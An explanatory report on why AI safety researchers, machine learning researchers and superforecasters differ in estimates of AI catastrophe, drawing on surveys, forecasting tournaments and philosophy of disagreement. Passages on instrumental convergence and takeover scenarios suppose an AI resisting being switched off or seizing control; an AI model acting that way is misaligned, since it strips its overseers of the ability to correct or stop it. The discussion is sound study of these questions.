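# Comparing AI Safety Researchers, Machine Learning Researchers and Superforecasters to Find Each Group's Assumptions

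## The three groups and what each has been asked

AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from advanced AI. Machine learning researchers study and build the methods that AI systems use. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. For about a decade, survey teams and forecasting organisations have asked members of these groups how soon AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Their answers often differ widely. In one 2023 debate, whose organisers picked people because they disagreed, one side's typical estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe was more than a hundred times the other's.

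Research fields find their mistakes through criticism, but most critics of a paper work in the same field as its author. They are good at spotting a bad step in an argument but much worse at spotting a premise they hold themselves, because it does not look like a step. An outsider who studies the same question without that premise may reach a very different conclusion, and tracing the difference can reveal the premise. A community-specific assumption is a premise that most of one group holds and comparable groups do not, that affects the group's conclusions, and that its members rarely argue for among themselves.

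Peter McCluskey, who took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament, wrote afterwards that because of time spent on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI, he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype. He therefore arrived unprepared to argue the opposite. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes his post. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, argues more generally that AI forecasting draws on too few disciplines, and that econometricians or historians of technology could help reveal its blind spots. However, outsiders can also be the ones who are missing something.

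### Who is in each group

No register of AI safety researchers exists, so each study decides for itself who counts as one. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a small summit for leaders in the field in February 2026 and agreed to share their answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, let respondents describe their own work, and found most of the safety researchers through one fellowship programme in Cambridge. They make up 9.3 percent of Field's 111 respondents, which would be about ten people. The number may be smaller, because all nine average scores that Field reports for them are multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. For the 2023 debate, Rosenberg and colleagues began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched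 more widely for safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject.

Few people go into AI safety work unless they already think the danger is serious, so their high estimates partly reflect who joined. Readers commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* also questioned how well the summit's guests represented the field. One estimated that they represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety. Another listed camps with their own outlooks, including the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Pause AI campaign, safety-minded academics in machine learning, and Anthropic. A third pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect human-level AI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. A premise that nearly every guest holds could therefore be a premise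 of one camp rather than of AI safety as a whole.

Machine learning researchers are easier to find, because they publish. The largest survey of them is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which Katja Grace and colleagues ran for the research project AI Impacts. It covers 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of the same kind of researcher. These researchers know how AI systems work, but many do not know the arguments that safety researchers start from. In Field's sample, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine learning conference and other academics, 63 percent had never heard of one central safety concept or had only heard its name. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the true share could be quite different.

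Nobody picks conference authors for their skill at prediction, and that skill is hard to check afterwards. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says that the earliest expert surveys were designed to map the range of opinion rather than to ask questions that could later be scored.

Superforecasters qualify on forecasting accuracy alone. Most of them finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and were added by the company that runs it. Their accuracy persisted from one year to the next, so luck does not explain it. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve within two years, and that in one large comparison the average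 question stayed open for 214 days. No one knows how much of the skill carries over to questions about the year 2100. Superforecasters also readily admit that they are not specialists in AI. One of them, asked about the future price of computing power, wrote of being "completely outside of my area of expertise".

The groups overlap, which blurs any contrast between them. Field accepted only people with graduate coursework or a year of professional experience in machine learning, so all of the safety researchers in that sample are also machine learning researchers, by a loose definition. A safety researcher who publishes at a big conference can also end up in a survey of conference authors without being identified as a safety researcher. Many safety researchers, and some superforecasters, have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources.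 According to a passage from the 2022 tournament's report, quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Several of the worried participants in the 2023 debate also had strong public records as short-run forecasters.

### The words in the questions

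Most figures in this literature are medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people answer 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 60 percent, the median is 2 percent, but the mean, or average, is nearly 14 percent because of the one answer of 60. Estimates of AI risk tend to include a few very high answers, so a group can seem much more worried when its mean is reported instead of its median.

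A conditional forecast is the probability someone assigns to one event if another happens. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 20 percent chance that a certain event will happen before then. If the event happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe drops to 6.2 percent, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates must average to the original one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Conditional forecasts are useful here because two people can agree on how likely an event is and still disagree about what it would imply about the risk of catastrophe.

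AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what people can do across most kinds of work. The exact definition changes from study to study:

- Sarma and colleagues mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at least as well as humans.
- The organisers of the 2026 summit asked about AI able to automate fully more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, physical jobs included.
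- Field's AGI is an AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.
- Surveys of conference authors ask about high-level machine intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues summarise as machines that outperform humans at every task.

An AI could meet Field's definition and still be unable to cut hair or lay bricks. Several guests at the summit said they would have given earlier dates for desk work alone. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement about dates, but that much of it remains among people with the same definition and information.

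Many of Field's respondents did not know the safety concept of instrumental convergence. This is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because those help with almost anything. An agent whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a factory would both do better with more resources, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off. If the hypothesis holds for AI, a system could come into conflict with people without having a hostile goal. Someone unfamiliar with the idea may reasonably ask why a machine would resist being turned off.

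The outcomes in the questions differ even more than the definitions of AGI do. Extinction means that no humans are left. In the 2023 debate, existential catastrophe covered both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that the human population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Global catastrophe has a much lower threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. A war that killed a billion people would count as a global catastrophe, but not as an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

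Grace and colleagues asked AI authors about a different outcome, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes as AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI systems took permanent control and billions of people lived on comfortably under them, an AI author could count that as disempowerment, but a participant in the 2023 debate had to leave it out because neither population nor output would have collapsed. One of the worried participants lowered their forecast partway through the debate, after deciding that an AI takeover would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe as the debate's organisers had defined it. The summit organisers also asked about extinction or disempowerment, but they set a deadline of 2100 and did not mention AI, and at least one guest was thinking largely of nuclear war.

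### Which study asked whom

The Forecasting Research Institute ran every study in the table below that includes superforecasters. It held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Specialists and generalists gave forecasts on nuclear, biological and AI threats and had incentives to persuade each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The 2023 debate followed the tournament. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute interviewed AI experts and a few superforecasters to generate informative forecasting questions. Since June 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the US public.

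| Study | When | AI safety researchers | Machine learning researchers | Superforecasters | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | No separate sample | Yes | None | Date of human-level AI; whether its long-run effect is good or bad |
| Karger and colleagues (XPT) | 2022 | Mixed into 32 "AI experts" | Mixed into the same 32 | 89 | Catastrophe and extinction by 2100; shorter-run developments |
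| Rosenberg and colleagues (debate) | 2023 | Among 11 "concerned" participants | No separate sample | 9 of 11 "skeptics" | Existential catastrophe by 2100; events that would change the estimate |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | No separate sample | 2,778 | None | Dates of AI milestones; extinction or disempowerment |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Published 2024 | No separate sample | No separate sample; 21 AI experts in all | 3 | Which events would be informative about AI risk |
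| Field | Published 2025 | About 10 or fewer | Most of 111, academic and industrial | None | Familiarity with concepts; agreement with nine statements |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP) | Since 2025 | No separate category | 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry | 60 | Progress, adoption and effects of AI |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | 2026 | 59 | None | None | Date of AGI; extinction or disempowerment; priorities |

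No row of the table has a separate sample in all three columns. No known study has sampled AI safety researchers, machine learning researchers and superforecasters separately and asked all three groups the same questions.

The XPT comes close to comparing all three groups. It asked everyone the same questions, but its organisers sorted the experts by the risk they studied, and the "AI expert" category included both safety researchers and other AI researchers. Another 15 experts worked on long-run risks in general, and some of them may have known the AI safety arguments better than some of the AI experts did. So when the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters disagree, we can't tell from the numbers alone which group machine learning researchers, taken separately, would agree with.

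The organisers of the 2023 debate chose participants by their views. Skeptics had to have put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT, and the organisers looked for concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This is a sensible way to find out why people disagree, but it cannot show how far apart the groups are on average, because the organisers selected for disagreement.

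Of these studies, LEAP has the best samples. Its computer scientists include top-cited researchers and people who wrote top-rated conference papers, and it uses the same questions for them and for superforecasters. In 2026 it covered the subjects on which the groups had disagreed most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a wave that ran in April and May. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the next wave, in which forecasters estimated the chance of a global catastrophe if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. LEAP has no category for safety researchers. It sorts experts into computer science, industry, economics and policy, and a safety researcher could be in any of them. The closest substitute is a tag for ties to effective altruism, which Murphy and colleagues apply to anyone whose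 work focuses on AI safety. They also apply it to people who merely endorse the movement or whose employer has received funding from it, and they describe the criteria as deliberately broad. The tag fits 28 percent of respondents and 14 percent of the people invited. It is used to correct the sample's balance and would be a poor way to identify a sample of safety researchers.

Field did give safety researchers, academics and industry staff the same questions, but left out superforecasters and had very few safety researchers.

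Comparing all three groups therefore requires using answers from different studies, and those answers are hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave much higher estimates than AI authors had given to a similar question. It gives five likely reasons: the audience had chosen to come, the populations differed, the wording had changed slightly, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Only the difference between the populations is what a comparison of groups is meant to measure.

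## How a gap between groups could reveal an assumption

Suppose two groups answer the same question about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and one group's typical estimate is 20 percent while the other's is 0.4 percent. An assumption may explain the difference, but nobody could identify it from the two numbers alone. Inferring it takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong.

The groups must have answered the same question, with the same outcome, deadline and conditions. Researchers then have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as one group having read a report that the other has never seen. If a gap remains, they can break the question into parts, find the part on which the groups disagree, and ask each group to suppose that the other is right about it. If the estimates then converge, the disagreement about that part was producing the gap. The organisers of the 2023 debate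 used two statistics to trace disagreements in this way, the value of information and the value of discrimination.

A premise that passes all these checks may still not be a community-specific assumption. The group may have defended it at length against every objection, in which case it is a conclusion that outsiders disagree with. A survey of probabilities can't show whether members argue for the premise or start from it, so someone has to read what they write for one another.

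### Three kinds of premise

Some premises are factual estimates, such as how quickly the cost of computing will fall or how often a trained system resists being switched off. People can hold these estimates out of habit, but once someone states one, others can in principle correct it by measurement.

Another kind of premise is the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the worried side in the 2023 debate had in mind the extinction of less intelligent species at the hands of more intelligent ones, while the skeptics thought of how slowly sweeping changes usually come. A forecaster who starts from new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, begins near zero, while one who starts from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived begins a good deal higher.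 Each side could accept every fact in the other's history and still disagree about which history AI resembles, and more data about past technologies or extinctions would not settle that disagreement.

Groups can also differ in their rules about which evidence counts. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two doctors who examine the same patient, read the same records and know the same facts. Theory A is somewhat simpler, and theory B fits the data a bit better. The doctor who cares more about simplicity gives theory A a 65 percent probability, while the one who cares more about fit gives it 35 percent.

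In arguments about AI, the most important rule may be how far to trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning. Two people might both think each step of a six-step argument is 90 percent likely if the earlier steps hold. One multiplies the probabilities and accepts the result, 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The other agrees on every step but has seen many tidy arguments fail for reasons nobody had listed, so divides that figure by ten and says about 5 percent. Similarly, Lohn mentions that the worried participants in the debate put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments than the skeptics did.

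A forecaster can usually list their factual estimates when asked and, with a little prompting, name the past cases they had in mind. A rule about evidence is harder to notice because it isn't a claim about AI, so it is probably the most likely of the three to go unexamined.

### An invented example

Let "catastrophe" mean one that advanced AI causes by 2100, so that there can be none unless advanced AI arrives. Then:

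P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe given advanced AI)

Four imaginary groups fill in the formula like this:

| Group | Chance of advanced AI by 2100 | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| D | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Groups A and B both put the chance that advanced AI will arrive at 80 percent, so debating dates would not help explain the fiftyfold gap between their estimates of catastrophe. The whole gap comes from how dangerous they expect the AI to be. Suppose both groups think that an advanced AI that tried to take control would cause a catastrophe half the time, but A puts the chance that it would try at 50 percent and B at 1 percent. If both groups were asked to assume that it would certainly try, A's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 20 to 40 percent and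 B's from 0.4 to 40 percent. Because this assumption closes the gap, researchers could investigate whether the disagreement may come from different premises about whether advanced AI would try to take control.

Groups C and D show the opposite problem, because they disagree but both give a total of 9 percent. C thinks advanced AI is nearly certain and mostly safe, while D thinks it is unlikely and nearly always disastrous. A survey that collected only the total would not detect this disagreement. If advanced AI arrived tomorrow and nothing else changed, C's estimate would rise to 10 percent and D's to 90 percent.

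Lohn shows that a large gap can also mislead readers about where the disagreement lies. Lohn asks people for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they don't know. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the third number and divides the first by the sum of the first two. A skeptic with 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 gets 0.1 percent, and a worried person with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gets 25 percent. These are the typical estimates that Lohn gives for the two sides of the debate. They are 250 times apart, but in this example both sides find the case for catastrophe equally strong. They differ only in how certain they are that catastrophe will not happen and how much they think is unknown. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but the reasons the participants gave suggest that they also disagreed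 about the case for catastrophe.

### Small probabilities

Percentage points hide most of the disagreement between very low estimates. Estimates of 0.1 and 1 percent are 0.9 points apart, and so are estimates of 50 and 50.9 percent, although 1 percent is ten times 0.1 percent. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, show the difference. Going from 0.1 to 1 percent raises the odds about tenfold, from 1:999 to 1:99, while going from 50 to 50.9 percent raises them only from 1:1 to about 1.04:1.

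The gap is better measured in odds, because evidence multiplies them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence strong enough to move one person from 0.1 to 1 percent would move another from 50 to 91 percent. The two sides of the 2023 debate, at 0.1 and 25 percent, had odds that differed by a factor of 333. Dividing one probability by the other gives nearly the same result when both are small, but understates the gap near certainty. For example, 99 percent is only 1.1 times 90 percent, but its odds are eleven times as high.

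Comparing odds also exaggerates differences that come from careless answers. If two people both think the answer is "basically no", but one writes 0.1 percent and the other writes 0.01 percent, their odds differ tenfold even though their views don't. For some decisions, the difference in percentage points matters more, because the expected number of deaths rises in proportion to the probability.

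### Other causes of a gap

The people who answer a survey may not represent their group. Christensen describes two friends who poll different but comparable populations and reach conflicting conclusions. Both may have reasoned well, since one sample may have been unrepresentative. A survey team can test for this selection effect by following up with a random sample of the people who ignored its first invitation and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If people join a field because they are already worried, as many do in AI safety, the team can test for that by surveying them before they join and again some years later.

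People may also interpret the same question differently without noticing. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. You can be certain of only a one in six chance, because you know of only one star, but a chance as high as four in six is plausible, because the three hidden faces might all have stars. Similarly, someone who takes "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" to mean "how strong is the evidence for one?" will give a lower number than an equally informed person who takes it to mean "how far are you from ruling it out?" To test for this, researchers can give random halves of each group different wordings, or ask people to write down what they took the question to mean.

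A large gap between groups can come from a difference in information rather than in assumptions. In one of Christensen's examples, a friend thinks it moderately likely that you had cereal for breakfast, while you clearly remember bacon and eggs. One test is to give both groups the same material and time to read it, then ask them again. If the outsiders change their answers, the insiders probably knew something useful, and if the insiders change theirs, they had been missing something. But a fair reading list is hard to write, because deciding what to include can depend on the assumption being studied.

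The gap could also come from how people use small numbers. Someone who rarely deals in probabilities may write 1 percent for anything remote, while a practised forecaster with the same opinion writes 0.01 percent. Researchers can check by asking both groups about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. If the same gap appears, it has little to do with AI. They can also ask for answers in the form "1 in 5,000", which makes it easier to tell a considered estimate from a loose way of saying "unlikely".

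Finally, incentives may bias people's answers. A safety researcher's funding may depend on the danger being serious, and an engineer's salary may depend on it being manageable. Forecasters have almost no incentive to distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance under the Brier score, a common measure of their accuracy. The score averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 1 percent, saying 0.1 percent worsens a forecaster's expected score by only about 0.00008, whereas answering 50 percent to everything gives a score of 0.25. Yet the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent matters enormously if the event is extinction, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Researchers can test for incentives by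 comparing anonymous answers with signed ones, varying the reward, or comparing people who do the same work for different employers.

Several of these causes can operate at once. The odds given by Groups A and B differ about sixtyfold. If clearer wording cut that to twentyfold and shared reading then cut it to fivefold, only the fivefold gap would be left for a difference in premises to explain. Even that could understate the effect of premises, because reading the same papers can persuade people of the premise itself, and so a difference in premises may have caused part of the gap that shared reading closed.

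### Which side is wrong, and what both sides miss

In Christensen's example, one person's watch reads 4:10 and a friend's reads 4:20. The watches are the same age and model and have been equally reliable, so each person has as much reason to distrust their own watch as the other's. The same reasoning applies to people who are equally good at a task. Suppose two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 percent. If asked beforehand who would be more likely to have made a mistake in such a case, each should have said they were equally likely. Christensen sees nothing in the disagreement itself that should change that answer.

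Groups A and B can likewise each attribute the gap between them to the other's assumption. B's members can say that A assumes machines will be ambitious, while A's members can say that B assumes they will be passive. Even if machine learning researchers and superforecasters both gave low estimates, that wouldn't show that the safety researchers had the odd premise, because the other two groups may both be unfamiliar with the same argument.

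Comparing the groups also can't reveal an assumption they all share. If all three assumed that only a handful of large companies could ever build advanced AI, their answers would show no gap there, even if the assumption were false. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, gives two examples of agreement that means little. In one, a tyrant has killed everyone who would have dissented. The other concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that divides philosophers into "One-Boxers" and "Two-Boxers". Kelly imagines a world with exactly the same arguments as ours, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to be a One-Boxer. Kelly argues that a student there should be no more confident in One-Boxing than a student here, since anyone can imagine a sensible Two-Boxer.

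Christensen disagrees, because people who have misjudged the evidence will almost certainly make the same mistake when they imagine how a sensible critic would judge it, while an actual critic might not. This is the best argument for surveying outsiders instead of asking insiders to imagine their views. It also suggests that when all three groups share a premise, we should find people who don't.

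### Beliefs that come from a community

A premise might seem discredited if we learn that people hold it because of the people around them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this worry through his own education in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published by the Gifford Archives. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford considered the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths very important. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an analytic sentence such as "Pediatricians are doctors" is true because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic sentence such as "Pediatricians are rich" also depends on the facts about pediatricians.

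Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, held that there were no analytic truths. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he worked hard at the arguments and decided that they failed. He noticed, though, that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and he could not believe that this was an accident. In some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

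Cohen turned the worry into a general argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to prefer a belief to its rival if you know that you have no good reason for the preference.
2. You have no good reason for it unless you can justifiably think your grounds better than those of the people on the other side.
3. Many people can see that their upbringing or training explains why they differ from the other side, and that it did not give them better grounds.

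It follows that those people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. In the AI version, a safety researcher who came to the field through friends and a web forum can ask what they would think today if they had spent those years in an ordinary machine learning lab, and someone in the lab can ask the reverse.

The argument does not apply to every belief that has a social cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who thinks that Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Srinivasan calls the fear that the origins of our beliefs will undermine them "genealogical anxiety", and remarks that it is not immediately clear why those origins should do so. Cohen himself makes an exception for people who learned as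 children that the earth is round. They would believe it was flat if they had grown up among flat-earthers, but they have overwhelming grounds for believing it is round.

A group can reply that it holds its view because it knows more. Safety researchers can say that they have spent years on questions that most conference authors have considered only while answering a survey. Superforecasters can say that long practice on questions with known answers has taught them how often alarming predictions turn out to be wrong. Cohen called this kind of reply the depth solution, because it claims that people inside a community see a deeper case for its view than outsiders do. He rejected it because someone who had heard the deeper case for the analytic/synthetic distinction at Oxford could be fairly sure that students at Harvard had heard an equally deep case against it.

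That answer is weaker for AI than for Oxford and Harvard, because Quine's students knew what the analytic/synthetic distinction was, while most of Field's respondents did not know a central safety concept. But knowing more arguments does not make someone a better judge of them, and a community that has spent years developing one line of thought may have spent little time looking for its flaws.

Philosophers have studied the simplest case, in which neither side knows more than the other. Kelly counts two people as "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that peers who disagree should give each other's conclusions equal weight. In his example, you and a friend, whom you think just as good a judge, watch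 a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to be 70 percent confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, you could add up the disagreements and conclude, without checking any results, that you were a much better judge than your friend, which Elga calls absurd.

Kelly argued in 2006 that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep their belief even though a peer rejects it. Christensen objects with the example of a diner splitting a restaurant bill who works out that each person owes $43, while 17 companions, all much better at arithmetic, say $45. The diner would be irrational to stay just as confident of $43, even if it turned out to be correct. Kelly took a more moderate position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), arguing that a reasonable person considers both the original evidence and what other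 people make of it. Kelly still rejects giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, because two people who had both misread the evidence could then become reasonable just by splitting the difference.

Elga accepts that 99 peers who agree should outweigh one who disagrees, provided that they reached their views independently. Members of a research community seldom do, because they have read the same essays and argued with the same colleagues, so a hundred of them provide far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. The three groups are also not peers of one another in Kelly's sense, since they have read different things and are good at different tasks.

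Christensen's rule for such cases is to judge who is more likely to have made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. You can discount a friend's belief that their child is the best violinist in the school, because parents generally overrate their children. By the same rule, a safety researcher may discount a skeptic's view because the skeptic has never read the main arguments, but not because the skeptic underestimates the risk. A superforecaster may point out that safety researchers chose their field because they were worried, but may not cite those researchers' high estimates as proof of poor judgement.

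The rule is hard to follow when one disagreement is connected to many others. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her views on abortion itself, she still believes that Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on the subject. Elga uses the case to show that giving peers equal weight need not force people to suspend judgement on everything controversial. The same reasoning may also explain how an assumption specific to one community could survive years of contact with outsiders. A safety researcher may think that a skeptic is wrong about how soon advanced AI will come, whether training gives a system goals, and how quickly governments would react, and so see no reason to listen to the skeptic about catastrophe. The skeptic can dismiss the researcher in the same way. They might make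 more progress with questions that will be answered within a year or two, because each can then see how often the other was right without first agreeing on anything else.

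## Surveys of machine learning and AI safety researchers

### The estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of a survey by AI Impacts. In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed every author it could trace who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Random subsets of respondents answered different versions of a question about extinction. The largest subset, 1,321 people, estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

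In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), another subset gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans would cause the same outcome by failing to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it should not be more likely than all of them together. Wording clearly affects these answers, so small differences between medians deserve little weight.

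The estimates have changed little over time. Besides the extinction questions, AI Impacts has asked authors to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2 percent in the 2019 survey, which a different team ran. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace wrote in its *FAQ* that the results were still "coming soon". The 2023 answers, the latest AI Impacts had published by then, date from less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

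Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the survey's framing of existential risk reflects its funding, part of which comes from backers of effective altruism. One reply is that the median does not depend on respondents who were already interested in the topic. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this little or very little, meaning the topic had at most come up in conversation a few times, gave a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 9 percent for those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

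An appendix to the paper shows a much larger difference. In one table, 71 percent of the surveyed authors who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, against 34 percent of those who had thought little. But the next table gives both groups a median of 5 percent for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so the medians of 9 and 5 percent on the extinction questions are safer to use.

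Surveys of AI safety researchers are much smaller. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38 percent) replied. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger advised caution because people's views may have affected whether they answered, and many respondents attached caveats that the totals leave out. A commenter on the post thought that knowing who had sent the survey might also have influenced people slightly.

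Bensinger's first question was how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The second was how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question was about extinction. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the post that set out the method, gives the wording.

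These questions match the AI Impacts questions poorly. If AI systems distracted people so well that civilisation stagnated for good, Bensinger's respondents could call that a drastic loss of value, but an AI Impacts respondent might reasonably say that humanity was neither extinct nor disempowered. If a terrorist used an obedient AI to kill everyone, the AI Impacts respondent would count it, but Bensinger's second question would exclude it because the AI did what its user wanted. Answers to Bensinger's first question also depend on whether more safety research would help, so someone certain of disaster whatever safety researchers did would have to answer zero. The closest match is between Bensinger's second question and the AI Impacts question about failing to control advanced AI, but even those two describe different outcomes.

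Clarke and colleagues (2021) used a question closer to the AI Impacts wording in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, without restricting how it came about. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 (56 percent) replied. The median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent.

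| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 conference authors, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 conference authors, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 conference authors, 2023 | Failure to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2,704 conference authors, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, if someone builds it | 5% | 9% |
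| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 10% | 23% |

The safety and governance researchers' median is about twice the conference authors' 5 percent. Superforecasters in the XPT put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, about a thirteenth of the authors' figure. These ratios are imprecise because the outcomes and dates differ. Still, in relative terms, the machine learning authors' median was closer to the safety researchers' than to the superforecasters', which counts against the common view that safety researchers are alarmed while the rest of the field thinks the danger is negligible.

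### What worries AI researchers most

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and asked them to answer "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 percent that complained about hype. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

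The 3.4 percent for existential risk leaves out some closely related answers. Another 4 percent were about aligning or controlling AI, 2 percent were about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 percent were about AI being unsafe in some unspecified way, and 1 percent were about people losing their agency. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent of the answers, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories.

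The result does not contradict the AI Impacts estimates, although Karanam presents it as a corrective to headlines about extinction. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and is sure that misinformation will get worse may well write "fake news" when asked for their biggest worry. Misinformation also came first when AI Impacts had authors rate eleven scenarios, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

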